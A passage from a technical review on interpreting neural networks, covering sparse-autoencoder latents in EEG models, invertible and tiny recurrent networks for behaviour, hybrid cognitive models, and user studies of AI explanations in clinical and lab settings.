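| Full response divided by energy removed | 0.28 | 0 of 27 |

Most of the apparent preference for alpha therefore came from the size of the edit. Some of it remained after matching, but the last row shows that even the direction of the result depends on how one measures size. Matching also changed the intervention, because in the dataset with the largest imbalance the matched edit typically weakened the alpha band by 12 percent, while the control edit removed its band completely. The comparison therefore shows how the latents respond to slightly weaker alpha waves, which may differ from their response when there are none.

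The remaining preference varied between models. The matched ratio averaged 1.81 for REVE, 1.41 for CBraMod and 1.02 for DINOv3. This pattern is consistent with training on EEG producing some sensitivity to alpha, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. The test recordings in the three datasets also came from only two, four and fifteen people.

Cao and colleagues then checked whether the latents that had responded most selectively to alpha removal were more active when alpha power was higher in unedited recordings, as an alpha detector should be. The correlation between latent activity and alpha power averaged −0.073 and was negative in 23 of the 27 combinations. Its absolute value averaged 0.143, compared with 0.101 for other latents that were equally active. These latents are related to alpha, but it would be wrong to call most of them alpha detectors.

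The study compared alpha with only one other band, so it does not establish that the latents respond to alpha specifically. It also does not show what any single latent represents, because the ratio averages over all latents. And since exactly 32 can be active at once, one latent may switch on only because another has switched off.

### Features that respond but don't affect the output

Even a latent that followed alpha perfectly might have no influence on a prediction. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two neurons, $h_1 + h_2$, and stronger alpha waves raise the first neuron by 1 and lower the second by 1. A latent for this pattern would track alpha exactly, but the output would not change with alpha. Later layers may also not use a feature at all. Both are especially likely in a foundation model, which needs many features to fill in hidden stretches of EEG and may need few of them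 to make a diagnosis.

The direct test is to change the feature inside the network, let the later layers process the altered activity, and see whether the output changes. Lin and colleagues did something similar when they erased the person's identity from a model's features and measured the effect on a classifier. Cao and colleagues had some comparisons with classifiers but left them out because the latents differed in how active they were, which made the results impossible to interpret.

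Some of the largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes moving away from the team's long-term aim of breaking models down into components and explaining how they interact. The team now puts more weight on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar change at Google DeepMind, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning internal activity into text, partly because the output of sparse autoencoders is itself complex. These descriptions would need the same test as latents, because one may accurately describe something in the activity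 that doesn't affect the prediction.

### An EEG network that runs backwards

A network built for the purpose can make its features easier to see. Schirrmeister and Ball (2025), in *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, trained an invertible network, which can recover its exact input from its output. Its main building block splits the input into two parts and changes only one of them:

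$$y_1 = x_1 + f(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2$$

If $x_1 = 5$, $x_2 = 2$ and $f$ multiplies by 3, the outputs are $x_1 + f(x_2) = 11$ and $x_2 = 2$. Subtracting $f(2) = 6$ from 11 gives back $x_1 = 5$. The function $f$ can itself be a neural network, because recovering the inputs doesn't require inverting it.

Schirrmeister and Ball trained a network to tell normal from abnormal EEG in a hospital collection of 2,993 recordings, using two minutes of each recording cut into two-second windows. Their network was 85.5 percent accurate, within the range of four conventional networks (83.4 to 86.2 percent). It represents each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, so running the network backwards from the centre of a cloud produces a prototype, an artificial recording typical of that class.

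The healthy prototype had stronger alpha waves at the back of the head, as neurologists would expect. The prototypes also differed unexpectedly below 0.5 Hz at the two forehead electrodes. Schirrmeister and Ball checked the recordings and found that healthy people did have stronger signals there at these frequencies. That confirms an association in the data, but its source is unclear. A wave slower than 0.5 Hz doesn't complete a cycle in two seconds, so it mostly reaches the network as a shift in the average. The forehead electrodes are also close to the eyes, so eye movements could be responsible.

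A prototype shows everything typical of a class, including features that don't help to identify it. So Schirrmeister and Ball also searched, one electrode at a time, for a signal that would make the network predict a given class whatever the other electrodes recorded. For abnormal EEG, the search found large slow waves at the sides of the head, a known sign of disease. Unlike the latents in the alpha study, these signals are tied to the network's output by design. But for several electrodes, the search found no signal that clearly indicated either class, which suggests that the network uses those electrodes only in combination with others, or hardly at all.

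They then trained a much smaller network to copy the first one's probabilities. It forms 64 weighted combinations of the electrodes, compares each with a one-second waveform, averages the similarity over time and adds up the weighted results. Every weight can be drawn on a page as part of a scalp map or a short wave. Like the original, the small network linked a very slow component at the front of the head to healthy recordings. The drawings fully explain the small network, but they only suggest how the original works, because a copy can give the same answers through a different computation.

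### Recurrent networks with one to four units

Networks for choice experiments can be even smaller, because each trial provides only a few pieces of information. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted GRUs with as few as one unit to the choices of individual animals and people. A one-unit network carries a single number from one trial to the next. After each choice, it updates that number using the action, its result and the reward, then converts the number into probabilities for the next choice.

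Classical learning models also carry a few numbers forward, such as an estimated value for each option. A psychologist writes the rule for updating those numbers, usually with 2 to 10 adjustable parameters, whereas a network with one or two units learns its own rule, with 40 to 80 parameters. Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 classical models, scoring each model on trials not used to fit it.

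In the animal experiments, the better of two options changed from time to time without warning. Networks with two units were enough for monkeys that chose between options directly, and for rats whose choices led to a reward through an intermediate step. Four units worked best for mice, which did a harder version in which the intermediate step also changed. The networks outperformed every classical model that stored the same number of quantities, though Ji-An and colleagues describe some of the improvements as modest. Larger networks did no better, which suggests that a few numbers are enough to summarise the information the animals carried from trial to trial.

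The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before they outperformed the classical models, but people in the three human experiments had done only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's data, then trained a small network for each person to copy the large one's probabilities for that person. For one typical mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. The best human networks had 5 to 20 units, too many to understand at a glance, but even those with two to four units beat classical models of the same size. A drawback for anyone studying individuals is that a pattern in one person's network may partly come from other participants.

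### Reading the dynamics

With two options and one unit, a graph can show everything the network does. Let $L$ be the network's current preference:

$$L = \ln\frac{P(A_1)}{P(A_2)}$$

An $L$ of 0 means the options are equally likely, and an $L$ of 2 means an 88 percent chance of choosing $A_1$. The graph shows how much $L$ changes after a trial, depending on its current value. Each possible event, such as "chose $A_1$, no reward", has its own curve. Where a curve crosses zero, that event no longer changes the preference.

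Different theories produce different graphs. Suppose a monkey prefers $A_1$, chooses it repeatedly and gets nothing. In a simple reinforcement learning model, the preference fades to indifference. A Bayesian model that assumes one option is the good one treats each failure of $A_1$ as if $A_2$ had been rewarded, so the preference passes indifference and shifts to $A_2$. The network fitted to one monkey settled at indifference, as in reinforcement learning. Its curves were also bent, meaning that the speed of learning depended on the strength of the existing preference. None of the classical models had this property.

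A two-unit network suggested a more specific rule, in which the value of an unrewarded option moves towards the value of the other option. In standard models with forgetting, it decays towards zero. Suppose a monkey chooses an option worth 0.2 when the alternative is worth 0.6, and the chosen option's value moves a quarter of the way to its target on each trial. If the monkey gets no reward, the standard rule lowers that value to 0.15, while the new rule raises it to 0.3. When Ji-An and colleagues added the new rule to a classical model, the model outperformed versions with ordinary forgetting and did nearly as well as the network.

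In the task with an intermediate step, each action usually led to one state and occasionally to the other. When a reward followed a rare transition, the networks moved towards indifference between the actions instead of towards either one. Animals that showed this effect more strongly tended to do better at the task (a correlation of 0.62).

### Replacing one part of a theory at a time

A tiny network replaces the whole classical model at once, but Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, replaced it piece by piece to find out which assumption was causing the poor predictions. Their 862 participants completed 617,871 valid trials, in blocks of 150, choosing among four options worth 1 to 100 points each, with payoffs that drifted over the block.

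They began with the best classical model they could find, which has six parameters. Like the rule Xie wrote for simulated participants, it combines a running value for each option with a habit of repeating or avoiding the last choice, but it also lets the values of unchosen options fade. They then loosened it in stages and tested each version on people whose choices it had not seen:

| Model | What it can use | Choices predicted |
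|---|---|---|
| Classical model | Fixed formulas for value and repetition | 60.6% |
| Flexible formulas | Same information, with small networks in place of the formulas | 60.8% |
| Context | Also the values of the options not chosen | 65.4% |
| Memory | A separate, learned memory of past rewards and another of past actions | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | Everything, combined in any way | 68.3% |

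Guessing would give 25 percent. Prediction changed little in the second row, even though the small networks could have learned almost any rule for updating a value. They learned one close to the classical formula, so the formula's shape was not what limited prediction. Prediction improved when the update could also depend on the other options' values, but it matched the unrestricted network only when the model had a separate memory of past rewards and actions.

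Eckstein and colleagues could then examine the learned memory. Its main component controlled sensitivity to reward. When this component was high, a small difference in points produced a large difference in value. It also predicted how quickly people responded, although the model had never received response times. Other components tracked either only the last few rewards or the whole reward history.

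They also let the models play the task alone. Suppose one option has given 40 and then 60 points, and another has given 80 and then 60. A model based on running averages rates the second higher, but people were more likely to stay with an option whose reward had risen. The memory model reproduced this, and the model with flexible formulas did the opposite. People also tended to repeat their choices, with an average run of 6.9, compared with 7.5 for the memory model and 4.5 for the model with flexible formulas. However, people cycled through all four options in turn somewhat more often than the memory model did.

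### Large networks as yardsticks

The bottom row of that table serves as a noise ceiling, which is how Oh and Gobet proposed using their models. Nobody can read the unrestricted network, but psychologists can use its score to see how much a simpler theory is missing. Without it, they wouldn't know whether 60.6 percent was a poor result or the best possible when people choose partly at random. Eckstein and colleagues credit Peterson and colleagues (2021) with applying the step-by-step version to gambling by replacing parts of a classical decision model with more flexible networks to test increasingly general theories. Binz and colleagues similarly used Centaur to find choices that a candidate rule had missed.

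A yardstick can also support a simple theory. People's choices become more variable when they have many turns left in a game, and psychologists disagree about whether this is real randomness or a pattern that their models fail to capture. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied 1,392 people who chose between two slot machines. After four trials in which they were told which machine to choose, participants had either one free choice or six. The analysis mainly concerned the first free choice, when participants had the same kind of information and differed only in how many choices remained.

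The classical model, fitted to each person, predicted 79.9 percent of these choices when one choice was left and 73.7 percent when six were left. Seven networks that were given each participant's identity averaged 81.9 and 75.9 percent. Both figures rose by about two points, so the gap between them stayed at about six points. If the extra variability in the longer games had contained a hidden pattern, the networks should have improved more on those games.

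This supports Luo and colleagues' view that much of the variability is random, but a network used as a yardstick shows only how well that network can predict from the data it was given. A choice that looks random may depend on a passing thought that nobody recorded. With too little data, a large network can also predict worse than the theory it is used to test. When Luo and colleagues used only each person's first game, the networks averaged 82.8 percent with one choice left and 75.3 percent with six, while the classical model reached 88.1 and 76.7 percent. In Eckstein and colleagues' study, the unrestricted network's lead over the classical model grew with more training data, so the true limit may be higher than 68.3 percent.

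Luo and colleagues also included a tiny GRU, which fitted the data worst of the seven networks but better than the classical model. This doesn't contradict the results of Ji-An and colleagues, who gave each subject a separate network. A single tiny network has little capacity to describe 1,392 different people.

### One readable model among many

A readable model that fits behaviour may still be wrong about how the behaviour arose, because other models could fit equally well. For example, Eckstein and colleagues found that two models with different structures both predicted 68.3 percent of choices. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations even for a single tiny network, so keeping a network small does not guarantee a unique explanation.

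*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a good imitation can differ from its source. A hidden Markov model jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. The paper's recurrent networks, trained on sequences from such models, reproduced how often each output appeared and how often one followed another.

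Inside, the networks worked differently. Without random input, their activity always settled at the same single point, rather than at a separate resting point for each hidden state. With random input, the activity circled through slow regions, and a small group of neurons pushed it from one region to the next. Torre and colleagues confirmed the role of these neurons by intervening on them, so their account of the networks is well supported. But it would mislead as an account of the source. When they increased the number of hidden states in one family of models from two to five, the networks did not form more slow regions, so counting the regions would give the wrong number of states.

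These networks had 50 to 200 units, which leaves much more freedom than one or two. Ji-An and colleagues ran a similar test on tiny networks, using simulated subjects that followed either reinforcement learning or Bayesian rules. The networks predicted as well as the true rule, and the best network had the same number of remembered quantities as the rule. The one-unit graphs also avoid part of the objection because they describe changes in preference, not weights. Two networks with different weights but the same graph would make the same predictions from the same starting point. If the network fits well, the graph is therefore a fair summary of the subject's behaviour, although several mental processes could still produce that behaviour.

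Eckstein and colleagues generated artificial choices from each of their models and could generally identify which model had produced them. They also recovered the memory model's main patterns from artificial data. Their method can therefore distinguish between the candidate models, but real participants may follow a rule that is not among them. Cao and colleagues had no features with known meanings to test against, and Luo and colleagues based their conclusion on data from real people, whose actual rules are unknown.

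The objection applies much less to a model that fails. If small networks that can learn almost any update rule still fall short when all they remember about rewards is one running value per option, that is evidence against the whole class of theories that assume such a limited memory, however many other models fit. The best-supported result of the hybrid study is therefore that people remember more than these values. The memory that Eckstein and colleagues describe is one good candidate for what else they remember.

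Evidence other than the choices themselves can rule out more of the possible explanations. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting Up for Failure*, trained recurrent networks on a memory task in which a person sees two coloured items and then reports the colour of one. People sometimes report the colour of the wrong item, especially when the two are close together. They generated training data under three error rules: no such mistakes, equally frequent mistakes at any distance, and more mistakes for nearby items. The networks reproduced the intended errors fairly well.

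The researchers then compared the networks' internal activity with recordings from macaques. Only networks trained on the third, most realistic version resembled the monkeys' brain activity, even on trials without a mistake. The known rule specified only the errors, not the mechanism behind them, so a network could reproduce it without working like a brain. The comparison with macaques is better evidence on that point because the networks were never trained on neural recordings.

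## Whether explanations help people find what a model uses

User studies test what readers get from explanations such as attribution maps, prototypes and drawings of a network's weights. People often confuse three outcomes of these studies. Participants may like an explanation, finding it clear or trusting the model more. They may make better decisions with it. They may also learn what the model uses, so they can say which changes to a recording would change the output. A heatmap could please a doctor and improve the diagnosis by drawing attention to a neglected part of a scan, yet still mislead the doctor about what the network responds to.

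### Tasks for participants

Researchers often test explanations by having people predict the model's output. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants learned to predict an image classifier's decisions, some with attribution maps and some without. A third group saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the image, regardless of the classifier. These maps made people worse at predicting its decisions, so an explanation doesn't help just by making people look harder at the image.

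In *ReShap* (2026), participants predict an Atari agent's next action from a simplified version of its policy. This tests whether people can understand the simplified version, but not whether it matches the original network. In a separate task, participants say how much they trust each version.

Other studies gave participants something specific to discover. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants matched summaries to three agents, one of which acted at random. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants looked for the event that made a simulated car switch policies, for example to one that tries to hit other cars. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not, and asked them what had caused an agent to fail. It measured satisfaction, trust and mental effort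 separately.

### Critical states and the decision to take over

In an early study, *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) examined when people would take control from a policy. They showed people what the policy does in its critical states, where by its own estimates a few actions are much better than the rest.

In the first experiment, 72 people judged policies for the video game Pong. One group learned only that the policy won 95 percent of the time. The other five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand, and each set was either all correct or had one kind of error. Trust fell significantly when the paddle made a wrong move, but not when an important state was missing or an unimportant one was included. Almost half of the people who had seen only correct play still chose to take over in a critical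 state.

The second experiment used two real networks for simulated highway driving. One was trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps; the other was trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. Sixty people saw either each network's critical states, a one-minute drive or randomly chosen states. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse network than from the better one. Their trust ratings also favoured the better network, but not significantly.

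The people who saw critical states were also less willing overall to take over from either network. They distinguished the two networks better, but put more trust in one that failed in some simple traffic situations. They also may not have learned what the networks use, because someone who sees a car brake at a crosswalk can't tell whether it detected the pedestrian or the stripes.

Luss and colleagues tested their own kind of important state on two Pac-Man policies, one that eats food and one that hunts the ghost. Participants decided which policy an explanation described. In the 32 responses that the researchers kept, people did significantly better with the important states than with rules from a decision tree. Participants called less than 5 percent of the state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25 percent of the rules, and rated the states higher. The study had no condition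 without an explanation, so it shows only which of the two worked better.

In that study, people preferred the explanation that helped them more. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary helped 20 participants answer questions about how several agents coordinate, but they showed only a limited preference for it over an older kind, so ratings alone would have missed most of the benefit. The researchers suggest the preference was limited because the older summary's flowchart layout was more familiar.

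### Finding a shortcut without a warning

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and the researchers warned only one group about this possibility.

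Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three explanations. SmoothGrad produces an attribution map. TCAV scores how much a prediction depends on concepts that the user has chosen, such as stripes. The third method lists the training images that most influenced the prediction. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
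|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know about the shortcut. That is a little too strong, because even without a warning, attribution maps and concept scores lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. People became hesitant, which might be enough to prompt another check in a hospital. But medians on a five-point scale are crude, and people who had a warning but no explanation even rated the shortcut model higher than the normal one.

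The attribution maps gave people little information about whether a classifier used a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely maps resembled one that marked only the shortcut, on a scale where unrelated images score near zero. For dog pictures with a planted tag, SmoothGrad's maps scored 0.76 when the classifier used the tag and 0.73 when it did not. Clark and colleagues found the same problem with watermarks. Concept scores gave fewer false alarms, but they can reveal a shortcut only if somebody has included it among the concepts.

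*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes another way to measure whether they do. Its measure evaluates the explanation methods themselves, but a difference between two sets of maps is useful to a person only if they notice it and understand what it means.

Finding what a model uses can be easier than understanding what that means. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people a simulated AI that judged whether someone near a railway was in danger. Each decision came with five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was using the background. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images.

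Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings when the five pictures kept the person's distance from the tracks the same (60.1) than when it varied (48.5). Ratings did not differ significantly between pictures where the irrelevant background stayed the same (55.0) and those where it varied (53.6). Only five of the 59 people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones.

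Participants were not asked what the AI was using, so some may have noticed the background and not minded. Müller and Klausing also cite earlier experiments in which similar explanations did help people detect biases. Those explanations usually isolated a single feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, while participants in this study had to notice a repeated background behind several changing details.

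### Sleep scorers and an EEG network

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professional sleep scorers doing their usual work of marking arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in EEG. An end-to-end network suggested arousals from overnight recordings of brain activity, breathing, pulse and movement. In the version with explanations, scorers also saw the network's confidence, DeepLIFT scores for the ten most important channels, and a chart of channel importance across all events.

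The eight scorers rated their trust in the network at 8.8 out of 10 with explanations and 7.3 without, and all of them said that explanations helped them check its suggestions. One said the work went much faster with explanations, but sessions with explanations took about twice as long overall.

When the scorers used the network to check their own scoring, they improved by one standard but not by another. Their average F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.56 against labels from the clinic whose data had trained the network. Against a consensus of the scorers and the clinic's labels, it stayed at 0.57, because they found more arousals but also accepted more false ones. The network may simply have led them to score more like the clinic. Neither standard is very reliable, since the scorers' agreement with one another was only slightly better than chance.

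Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30 percent when scorers used the network as a check. That figure divides the scorers' F1 by the network's own F1 on the same recording:

| Use of the network | Scorers with the network | Network alone |
|---|---|---|
| As a check, explained | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| As a check, unexplained | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| From the start, explained | 0.54 | 0.64 |
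| From the start, unexplained | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The scorers' own results differ much less, and when they used the network from the start, they did slightly better without explanations. Each row also comes from a different patient, and all the scorers in a row scored the same patient, so the differences could be due to the patients. The 30 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that explanations improve decisions.

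Scorers sometimes trusted the network too much. One scorer said the network had marked 95 percent of arousals correctly. With the network's help, this scorer found 75 of the 76 consensus arousals but also marked 236 false ones, up from 156 without it.

Six of the eight scorers could name recurring patterns in what they thought the network used, such as a faster heart rate or a change in breathing. Breathing and pulse ranked highest in the chart, although clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the EEG. One scorer remarked that the network used very different data than a human scorer would, and another wanted it to give more weight to the EEG.

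These ideas can be wrong if the attribution scores are wrong. Kraft and colleagues used random noise as the baseline and accepted that it might distort the scores for some channels. They saw this as a chance to learn whether scorers would recognise unfaithful explanations. The scorers rated the explanations' plausibility at 8.5 out of 10, but that doesn't establish whether the chart was right. Replacing the breathing channels and running the network again would be a better test.

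### Other studies with clinicians

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided and 15.7 days with a network's predictions. When they also saw explanations, which were similar image parts from the training data, their error was 14.3 days, not a significant further improvement. The network alone was off by 9.4 days. The explanations slightly raised the clinicians' confidence but had no significant effect on their trust, and some clinicians did worse with them. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more.

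Several other studies found that predictions help but explanations add little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw predictions. Their accuracy was 88.5 percent when they also saw attribution maps, again not a significant gain. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces found the support useful, but it had little effect on their overall performance.

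Extra information can also mislead. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that high confidence scores made 28 healthcare professionals trust a breast cancer system more but diagnose less accurately. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias, but the drop doesn't show that they did harm, because it also includes the effect of the bad advice.

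In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 people without medical training classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. If the AI is usually right, people can become more accurate just by following it more often.

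*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that explanations can help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones even if they don't reliably expose shortcuts. This is a fair reason to use them in a clinic, though users may still not learn what the model relies on. Clinicians may not want to know that anyway. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), developers of a system that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants expected clinicians to want technical explanations, but the clinicians wanted to rewatch the parts of the video that the system rated high-risk and judge for themselves.

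### Right answers from an unfaithful explanation

People can predict a network's output correctly from a false explanation. Suppose a depression network relies on Ellie's follow-up questions about therapy, but an attribution map highlights the participant's answers. A reader who predicts "depressed" whenever the map highlights talk of therapy will usually be right, because the questions and answers occur together. The mistake would show only if someone deleted the questions and kept the answers, because the reader would expect the same output but the network's could change.

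A better user study therefore asks people to predict how the network's output will change when its input does, then runs the network to check. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved such predictions. The result shows only that people understood the effects of the changes tested, and common sense may be enough to predict some of them.

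Finding a real shortcut with an attribution map doesn't prove that the map is faithful to the model. Clark and colleagues discuss a well-known case in which Lapuschkin and colleagues saw that a map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, then found that the watermark appeared in only one class. The case helped persuade many people that attribution maps show what a network has learned, but the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier hadn't used it.

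A reader's failure also doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Müller and Klausing simulated their AI, so its explanations were correct by design, but most participants still didn't rate it lower for using the background.
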